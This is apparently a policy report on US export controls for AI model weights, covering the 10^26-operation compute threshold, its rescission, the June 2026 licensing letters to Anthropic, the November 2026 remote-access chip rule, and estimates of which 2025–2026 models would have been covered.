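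Unlike the reinforcement learning curve, the pretraining curve shows no ceiling within the range that researchers have tested. A single total for both stages therefore combines operations that differ greatly in how much they change a model's abilities. The first 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning may change those abilities more than the next 10^24.

The study partly supports counting compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of their training runs and accurately predicted the rest, including for a run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. So compute predicts the results of reinforcement learning when the method is fixed, much as BIS said it did for pretraining with a fixed architecture. But companies use different methods, which have different performance ceilings.

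The base model also makes a large difference. The survey reports that in the same study, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then surpassed it. This is a point in favor of thresholds, because the compute spent on a strong base model still matters when much of a model's ability comes from post-training. Guo and colleagues credit some of R1's success to its base model, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

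The growth of post-training therefore had two opposite effects on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Large post-training runs push more models over the threshold. If a developer pretrains a closed model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses as many again on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Because BIS counted all training, its rule would have covered such a model, provided it was ahead of the models with published weights. Small runs, like R1's, make models more capable while leaving them far below the threshold.

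The second effect does more damage to the case for the threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold through a huge post-training run has probably built a model that officials would want to examine, but a model that gains a similar ability for a few hundred thousand dollars never comes to their attention. However, R1 depended on a base model that cost nearly twenty times as much as the reasoning stage, and applying the same methods to a larger base should produce a stronger model. Compute can still help identify the best models, even if it fails to identify every model with a particular dangerous skill.

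Large post-training runs also make it harder to know in advance whether a model will need a license. BIS assumed that developers set a compute budget before training begins, but a company can resume reinforcement learning at any time, and often does so to produce an updated version. If the first version used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the company could store it in Singapore without a license. An update with 6 × 10^24 more operations would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26, and sending the new weights to the same site might require a license.

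DeepSeek's recipe for R1 suggests a way to leave some training compute out of the count. The developers trained one copy of the base model with reinforcement learning, used it to help produce examples, and then trained a fresh copy of the base on those examples. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a base model and another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It then uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base on the resulting model's answers. Those answers account for less than 2 percent of the released copy's training, so under the synthetic data note the official total is 6.1 × 10^25, about half of the operations the laboratory used. BIS could have objected that the first copy's reinforcement learning was one of the steps in training the second, but under the note it seems to count as the training of a separate, data-generating model.

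### Capability added after training

BIS did not count operations used to run a finished model, although running it longer can improve its answers a good deal. When Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 16 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9 percent to 86.7 percent, with no change to the weights or the number of training operations. Tools such as search engines and calculators can also improve a model's answers. R1 couldn't use them, but its developers planned to add this ability through more reinforcement learning. BIS would have counted the operations for that training, but not the use of the tools afterward.

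Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how far a developer could substitute inference for training. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request as a model trained in the most efficient way could replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The benefit usually leveled off after that, but it continued for longer in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times as much inference could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training.

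In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished between inference used when customers run a model and inference used inside the laboratory as part of training. He argued that a large increase in the first kind would undermine governance based on training compute, because a model's training would no longer determine what it could do. It would also make open weights, and the theft of closed ones, less important, since whoever had the weights would need a lot of computing power to get the best results from them. Ord thought the effects of the second kind were harder to predict. A laboratory could use long reasoning to get better answers from a model, train the model on those answers, and repeat the process, which might be a form of self-improvement.

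Ord's first argument weakens the case for a threshold based on training compute, because a buyer could raise a model's performance after delivery. It also weakens the case for licensing weights at all and strengthens the case for controlling chips, which BIS did in the same rule. R1 belongs partly to Ord's second kind, since its training consisted largely of generating long answers and learning from the good ones. BIS would have counted at least the compute used for learning.

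Pistillo and Villalobos recommended adding heavy inference to the training total. If a developer used enough inference to match a hundredfold increase in training compute, regulators would treat the model as if it had received that increase. They expected heavy inference to make every request more expensive, so developers may have little reason to avoid a threshold this way. They also expected that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models, because in mathematics and coding even a model trained with 10^22 or 10^23 operations might qualify.

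The argument about expense is convincing for a company that answers millions of questions a day. It is less convincing for a malicious group with a stolen copy of the model, which might need good answers to only a few dozen questions and could run the model hundreds of times on each.

A more basic problem with the proposal was that an exporter would have had to classify the weights before anyone had decided how long the recipient would let the model reason or how many answers it would generate for each question. BIS could have told exporters to assume a fixed amount of inference, or to test the model with several amounts of inference and report the best result. The second method would have measured what the model could do, so the number of training operations would no longer have determined whether it needed a license.

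## Why the control was dropped and what replaced it

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before any developer had to comply, so BIS never had to decide how to count discarded samples or estimate T for a real model. The companies and governments that had pushed to end the rule were mostly concerned with chips.

### Chips and weights in the objections of early 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule five days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Comments were due by May 15, 2025, the day most of the license requirements would start to apply.

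Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, attacked the rule on the day BIS released it. The cloud company Oracle had objected a week earlier, and in February Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits on chips for countries outside the list. Two members of the European Commission complained that the rule restricted chip exports to some EU countries but not others. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq, describes "considerable pushback" from US allies and AI industry leaders, who argued that the rule could make American companies less competitive and hold back innovation.

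The rule also had supporters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed it in an April 2025 submission to the Commerce Department. The changes it requested also concerned chips. It wanted countries with secure data centers to be able to get more chips through agreements between governments, and it wanted BIS to lower the number a buyer could import without a license and spend more on enforcement.

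The control on weights also had critics, but they were fewer and less vocal. ITIF objected that the rule treated closed and open models differently, and CSIS warned that it would push foreign developers toward publishing their weights. Neither organization's main objection was to the 10^26-operation threshold.

Chipmakers stood to lose sales to most of the world, and more than a hundred governments learned how much computing power their countries would be allowed. A developer of closed models had much less to lose, because it could still sell access through an API and, if it met the storage conditions, keep copies of its weights in its own data centers abroad. The presumption of denial would have hurt it only if it wanted to give the weights of its best model to a foreign customer, which most closed developers avoid for commercial reasons. The campaign that brought down the rule is therefore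 weak evidence about whether a compute threshold was a good trigger for licensing weights.

### The announcement of May 13, 2025

BIS explained its decision in a press release. The Commerce Department claimed that the rule "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department also complained that the rule had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a statement in which BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

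These objections are to the whole scheme, and they apply most clearly to the national allocations and the vetting of data centers. They don't address whether weights need protection or whether training compute is a good measure of a model. BIS didn't cite the notes to ECCN 4E091 as an example of excessive complexity, though one could argue that they were.

On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents on chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to industry on preventing chip diversion, and a warning about Chinese-made advanced chips. BIS updated its press release three days later.

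To remove the entry for weights from the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS had to publish another rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, because a press release can't amend the Code. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency planned to do so but had not said when it would issue a replacement or what the replacement would contain. In the meantime, ECCN 4E091 stayed on the control list, and its license requirement formally began to apply on May 15.

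The decision immediately affected cloud companies, which red flag 28 had required to ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they planned to export a model trained on rented chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this requirement as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from developing AI on American cloud services, and concludes that dropping the rule appeared to reopen the loophole. The weight control had therefore also indirectly limited who could rent chips. The administration returned to the problem of chip rental eighteen months later and solved it without controlling weights.

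### A control in force but not enforced

The gap between the regulations and the press release put cautious exporters in a difficult position. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a BIS advisory committee in June that she would advise a client "to comply with the rules as they are published". She noted that senior officials were promising tougher enforcement and had considered lengthening the period in which they could bring some cases. She didn't want to have to defend a client later by pointing to something on a website.

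Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said at the same meeting that officials had told some companies they could still use the rule's new license exceptions, even though BIS had promised to withdraw the rule. Some of the association's members were also unsure whether BIS's chip rules from 2022 and 2023 still applied.

The security conditions for storing controlled model weights abroad were due to apply from January 15, 2026, but BIS had promised in its press release not to enforce them. A developer that complied as a precaution would have to pay for secure facilities and outside assessments, while a competitor relying on the press release could avoid those costs.

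BIS made one known attempt to end the confusion before November 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that on February 26, 2026, the agency sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on March 13. In the government's regulatory agenda, BIS had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the 2025 changes and issuing a more streamlined framework. Because of the word "portions," exporters couldn't be sure that the rule would remove the entry for weights.

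Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also challenged the press release. On November 19, 2025, she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect, and BIS had not done so.

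On May 12, 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was a rule and that none of the law's exceptions applied. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO considered the planned rescission and the order not to enforce separately. It accepted that the rescission was not yet a final action, since BIS hadn't begun the necessary rulemaking. But the order not to enforce already applied to every regulated company and had future effect, so it met the usual legal definition of a rule.

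Commerce's best argument was that the order fell under an exception for matters of internal agency procedure that don't substantially affect outsiders. The GAO rejected this because the order suspended licensing, reporting and compliance duties for private companies. Commerce had also undermined its own argument by stating that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

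Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The GAO can't overturn an agency's actions, so the decision had limited practical effect. Congress could have passed a resolution against the press release, but it would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes in both houses to override his veto.

For exporters, the decision mostly confirmed Laird's advice. Pillsbury told clients that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that exporters of covered weights in particular should keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a transfer made in July 2025 could be penalized until July 2030. That is about a year and a half into the next president's term, and a later administration might not feel bound by the press release. General Prohibition 10 forbids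 dealing with an item that one knows was exported illegally, so a contractor or foreign data center that later handled the weights could also be at risk.

The risk of prosecution was probably small because, as Pillsbury noted, companies could argue that they had relied on the government's own announcement. But the remaining uncertainty was strange, since BIS had chosen the threshold partly because companies could plan around it. A developer could work out its operation count well enough and still not know whether the government would ever enforce the control.

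### The review arrangement of June 2026

By the time the GAO ruled, the administration had shifted its attention from how much compute went into a model to what the model could do. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order set up a voluntary framework for the government to spend up to a month examining the most advanced systems for national security risks before their public release, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

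The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* describes the order as mainly concerned with the capabilities of frontier models: how to benchmark them, who gets early access, and how companies should coordinate a release with the government. This resembles the second stage that Heim and Koessler wanted, except that they wanted to use compute to determine which developers had to go through it. A voluntary system doesn't need that filter because developers choose whether to take part.

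The arrangement was still being developed at the end of June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a developer that had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

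### Export controls on two closed models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department also imposed a mandatory requirement. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick that required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had limited Mythos, a more powerful model, to a few users because of its hacking abilities.

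The requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on to officials. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI official, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models,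 including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

ECCN 4E091 played no part in this. It was still on the control list, but BIS wasn't enforcing it, as Reddie correctly noted. Several other commentators mistakenly thought it had been removed. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump had rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered the control list an unlikely basis for the order because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025.

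Enforcing the control wouldn't have achieved what the officials wanted. It covered copies of the weights, but people abroad could use both models while the weights stayed on servers in the United States. The rule also waived the license requirement for permanent regular employees of American companies, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working with the weights. If the danger is that users will trick a model into writing attack code, controlling exports of the weights won't prevent it, whatever the compute threshold.

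Mayer Brown explains that Commerce instead relied on two other provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS had often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies, but it had never used this provision to require a license for every foreign person, most of whom have no connection with those services.

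The harder legal problem was whether answering a query is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. The Harvard essay argues that the same reasoning applies to using a model remotely. Under BIS guidance, a "release" of technology has to reveal something about the technology, and a user who gets an answer from Fable sees neither its weights nor its source code.

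Commerce could have answered that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. BIS still doesn't treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be enough to create one. The comparison fits the text of the regulations well, though distillation may be the more practical threat, as DeepSeek's small models suggest.

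Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, that particular outputs could be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. This would fit the government's concern about cyberattacks. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of output, and didn't identify the controlled items the outputs would help to make.

A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Miller (2026) reported on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls on both models after a review. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

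The June letter avoided the worst fault of a compute threshold because officials acted on a report about what a specific model could do, and they did so within days of its release. But Anthropic couldn't have foreseen the requirement. Under the 2025 rule, a developer could compare its operation count with a published number, whereas no regulation in force on June 11 indicated that Fable would need a license the next day. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a consistent capability test would also have covered a competitor's model that the letter didn't. Just Security noted that other developers couldn't tell whether they would face the same treatment, and Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to create a licensing process with real criteria.

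### The interim final rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry for weights through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the American chips they can't buy. BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and published it on November 19, exactly a year after Warren's request to the GAO.

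The timing was partly political. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS administers.

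The press release and the rule use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote in the rule attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI chip" is the kind of chip that BIS used to call an advanced AI chip, so the new term doesn't mean that BIS had adopted a higher standard of capability.

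Under the new control, a company needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across a single data center or several operating as one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

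The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Japan buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license for the change of use. BIS gave data centers that already had such customers 90 days to obtain a license. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts for online shops and social media, because it saw less danger in them.

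The new threshold counts capacity, while the old one counted the operations that had gone into a finished model. Using the White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP was about 1,700 advanced chips, 12 million comes to roughly 760. In 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at full speed. At 40 percent of that, a run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

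or about ten and a half years. A Chinese company that stays below the new line at one data center has no realistic chance of training a model there that would have reached the old one.

DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3 on Nvidia H800s, which each have about the same TPP as the chips in the White House estimate. On 760 H800s, the same run would take about five months, and the reasoning work on R1, at 147,000 chip-hours, would take eight days. The rule thus makes it much harder to pretrain a leading model on rented chips, but a company that already has a good base model could still do valuable post-training below the threshold. It could perhaps also rent from several unconnected data centers that are each below the threshold, although the operators would have to be sure that the sites weren't linked.

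The November rule covers running models as well as training them. BIS says it aims to deny hostile governments the computing power to do either for purposes such as weapons development and cyber espionage. A limit on computing capacity suits this aim better than a count of past training operations, because the same chips can train and run models and the data center operator doesn't need to know how a customer made its model.

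The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Otherwise, the worldwide license requirement for chips ended with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the change that extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to every destination, along with one license exception for chip manufacturing.

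John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had used for years. His statement (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)) is about chips and doesn't mention weights. In the rule's summary, BIS noted that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and described its removal as formalizing the May 2025 announcement. BIS gave no separate reason there for ending the control on weights, such as a problem with the 10^26-operation threshold or a reduced danger from diverted weights.

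### Weights without an entry of their own

Three of the earlier examples have different outcomes after November 2026. A French company that trained a closed model on American chips can sell a copy to a bank in Mumbai without a license under ECCN 4E091, because the entry no longer exists. An American laboratory can copy its weights to Malaysia without meeting the storage conditions. The cloud provider in Oregon no longer has a red flag based on a customer's model, and the new license requirement doesn't seem to replace it, because a data center that buys its chips inside the United States doesn't export them. The remaining gap is largest for Chinese-owned companies renting chips in the United States, the customers discussed in the National Law Review article.

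The legal status of exports made while the rule went unenforced is less certain. Pillsbury warned in May that nobody knew how a formal rescission would treat past transactions. A repeal doesn't ordinarily excuse earlier violations, but BIS would have trouble justifying a penalty under a rule it says it never enforced.

Unpublished American weights are still subject to some export controls. They presumably count as EAR99, so a developer may need a license to send them to a sanctioned buyer or for weapons work. BIS can also send another "is informed" letter, which would be on firmer legal ground if it covered the weights rather than access to the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law because they are the technology itself. He also warns that controlling them could keep foreign researchers in American laboratories away from the models they are trying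 to make safer, a problem BIS anticipated in 2025 with its waiver for employees.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS might bring back a general control through ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for technologies that the agency wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent entry. Once BIS had identified the "technical parameters" of the models that worried it, it could publish them there, and every developer would know which models were controlled. Mayer Brown didn't propose any particular parameters. A compute count would be the easiest for developers to apply, but covering the jailbreak that led to the June letter would have required a test of hacking ability and safeguards.

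The main proposal in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote use of items that are subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Its sponsors were responding to rented chips, but a closed model is arguably also subject to the EAR, so the bill might give BIS the power over APIs that Commerce assumed it already had when it wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power.

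Reddie sees a broader move from controlling items such as weights and chips toward controlling who may use a model and for what. This targets the risk more directly when models stay on their developers' servers, but it makes companies responsible for judging their users' intentions. It also does not address copied or stolen models, the case BIS had in mind when it wrote ECCN 4E091.

Officials have also tried to restrict weights through conditions on chip sales. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes a rule on exports to China that requires the seller to list certain foreign customers who will rent the chips remotely and to verify restrictions on those customers, including limits on transferring model weights. Such a condition depends on who supplied the chips and who rents them, so it does not apply to a developer that trains a model on its own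 hardware in the United States and sends the finished model abroad.

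## Which models of 2025 and 2026 the line would have covered

BIS did not list the models that ECCN 4E091 covered, and most leading developers keep their operation counts secret, so any list relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that three closed models released in 2025 used more than 10^26 operations in training: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have been a fourth. GPT-5 scored higher than any of them on Epoch's index of general capability but probably used less training compute than the threshold.

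### How outsiders estimate training compute

Of the three methods for estimating training compute in *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, Epoch prefers the 6ND formula because it needs the fewest assumptions. The formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. If the developer hasn't published those numbers, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Utilization is usually between 30 and 50 percent in large training runs.

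GPT-4.5 shows how the hardware method works. From satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the low estimates give

40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

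and the high ones give 5.7 × 10^26. At 30 percent utilization, the low result falls to 9.3 × 10^25, just under the threshold. GPT-4.5 was still probably above it, since that result requires the chip count, the duration and the utilization all to be near the bottom of their ranges.

The third method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curves to estimate the compute of other models. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they run. It also warns against using these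 estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship.

Epoch has published two figures for GPT-4.5, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations gives 6.4 × 10^25, based on benchmarks, while its May 2026 table gives 3.8 × 10^26. The hardware evidence favors the higher figure. The benchmark-based figure is probably too low because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size.

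Epoch labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which means it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate 90 percent of the time. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. Epoch normally records fine-tuning compute separately, but BIS included it in the legal count, so these figures may understate that count for models with a lot of post-training.

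### Twelve models under three versions of the test

The table applies the fixed threshold, Note 2 as BIS enacted it, and BIS's promise in the preamble to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one. It assumes that BIS enforced the entry from the start and kept it through the end of 2026. The table measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and so resembles the "aggregate of widely used benchmarks" in Note 2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points on the index.

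| Model and release | Estimated operations | Uncertainty | ECI | Above 10^26? | Controlled under Note 2? | Controlled under the preamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open, January 2025) | 3.5 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | 139.9 | No | No | No |
| Grok 3 (closed, February 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | Factor of 10 | 139.2 | Yes | Yes | No, narrowly |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed, February 2025) | 3.3 × 10^25 | Factor of 10 | 142.0 | No | No | No |
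| GPT-4.5 (closed, February 2025) | 3.8 × 10^26 | Factor of 10 | 137.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 143.4 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, until July 2025 |
| Grok 4 (closed, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Factor of 31 | 147.4 | Probably | Probably | Probably, until January 2026 |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Factor of 31 | 150.0 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
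| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open, December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | 146.5 | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | No estimate | – | – | Unknown | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, 2026) | No estimate | – | – | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed, 2026) | No estimate | – | – | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Gemini 4 (closed, 2026) | No estimate | – | – | Probably | Probably | Probably |

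The numbers are from Epoch's May 2026 table, except the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4, which is from the mid-2025 list. That estimate is a judgment based on the likely size of Anthropic's other models. The mid-2025 list also gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which would not change its status.

The results under Note 2 depend on T, the number of operations needed to match the best published model with the most efficient published methods. Training the leading open models of 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. T would have reached 10^26 only if other developers had needed about 17 times as much compute as Moonshot to match it. The threshold for closed models would therefore have stayed at 10^26, however good the open models became, unless BIS had told officials to calculate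 T with older methods.

Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the weights on July 27. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 did, about 5.5 percent, its training would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek used about a seventh as many for V3, so even K3 may not have raised the threshold.

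There is no reliable public estimate of the training compute for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Epoch's May table also has no operation count for earlier closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best evidence that the newest models are above the threshold is that a run of that size now costs little compared with what their developers spend. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. Most of that probably went to experiments and to serving customers, but a leading developer is unlikely to have kept its main training run so small.

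### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors

Each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI instead focused on post-training a smaller model.

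In Epoch's explanation, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024. New reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

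According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training a model of that size would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had, while rivals were winning customers, especially for coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of that went to experiments, which BIS apparently would not have counted toward the threshold.

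Epoch's estimates of the compute used for each model are less certain than its conclusion that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 used just over 1.5 times the estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, it was above the threshold.

The rule's treatment of synthetic data could also have put GPT-5 over the line. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated data for it, a question BIS had answered in the technical notes to ECCN 4E091. Under those notes, if answers from GPT-4.5 had accounted for more than 10 percent of GPT-5's training, OpenAI would have had to add GPT-4.5's training compute, for a total of about 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch offers no evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, but only OpenAI could have ruled it out.

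Epoch expected the decline to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing at its recent pace unless the whole run grew too. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This fits the prediction, as does OpenAI's compute spending, which Epoch estimates is growing about threefold a year. GPT-6 therefore probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, but this can't be confirmed without an operation count.

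### How long a model would have stayed controlled

If BIS had followed the preamble, a closed model would have needed a license only until a better open model appeared. Estimates of the usual delay depend on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI compares models on its general index and on narrower tests of hacking and visual reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached the score of each new open model.

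The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

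| Published | Measure | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | About 3 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks (GLM-5.2) | Almost 7 months | AISI |
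| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

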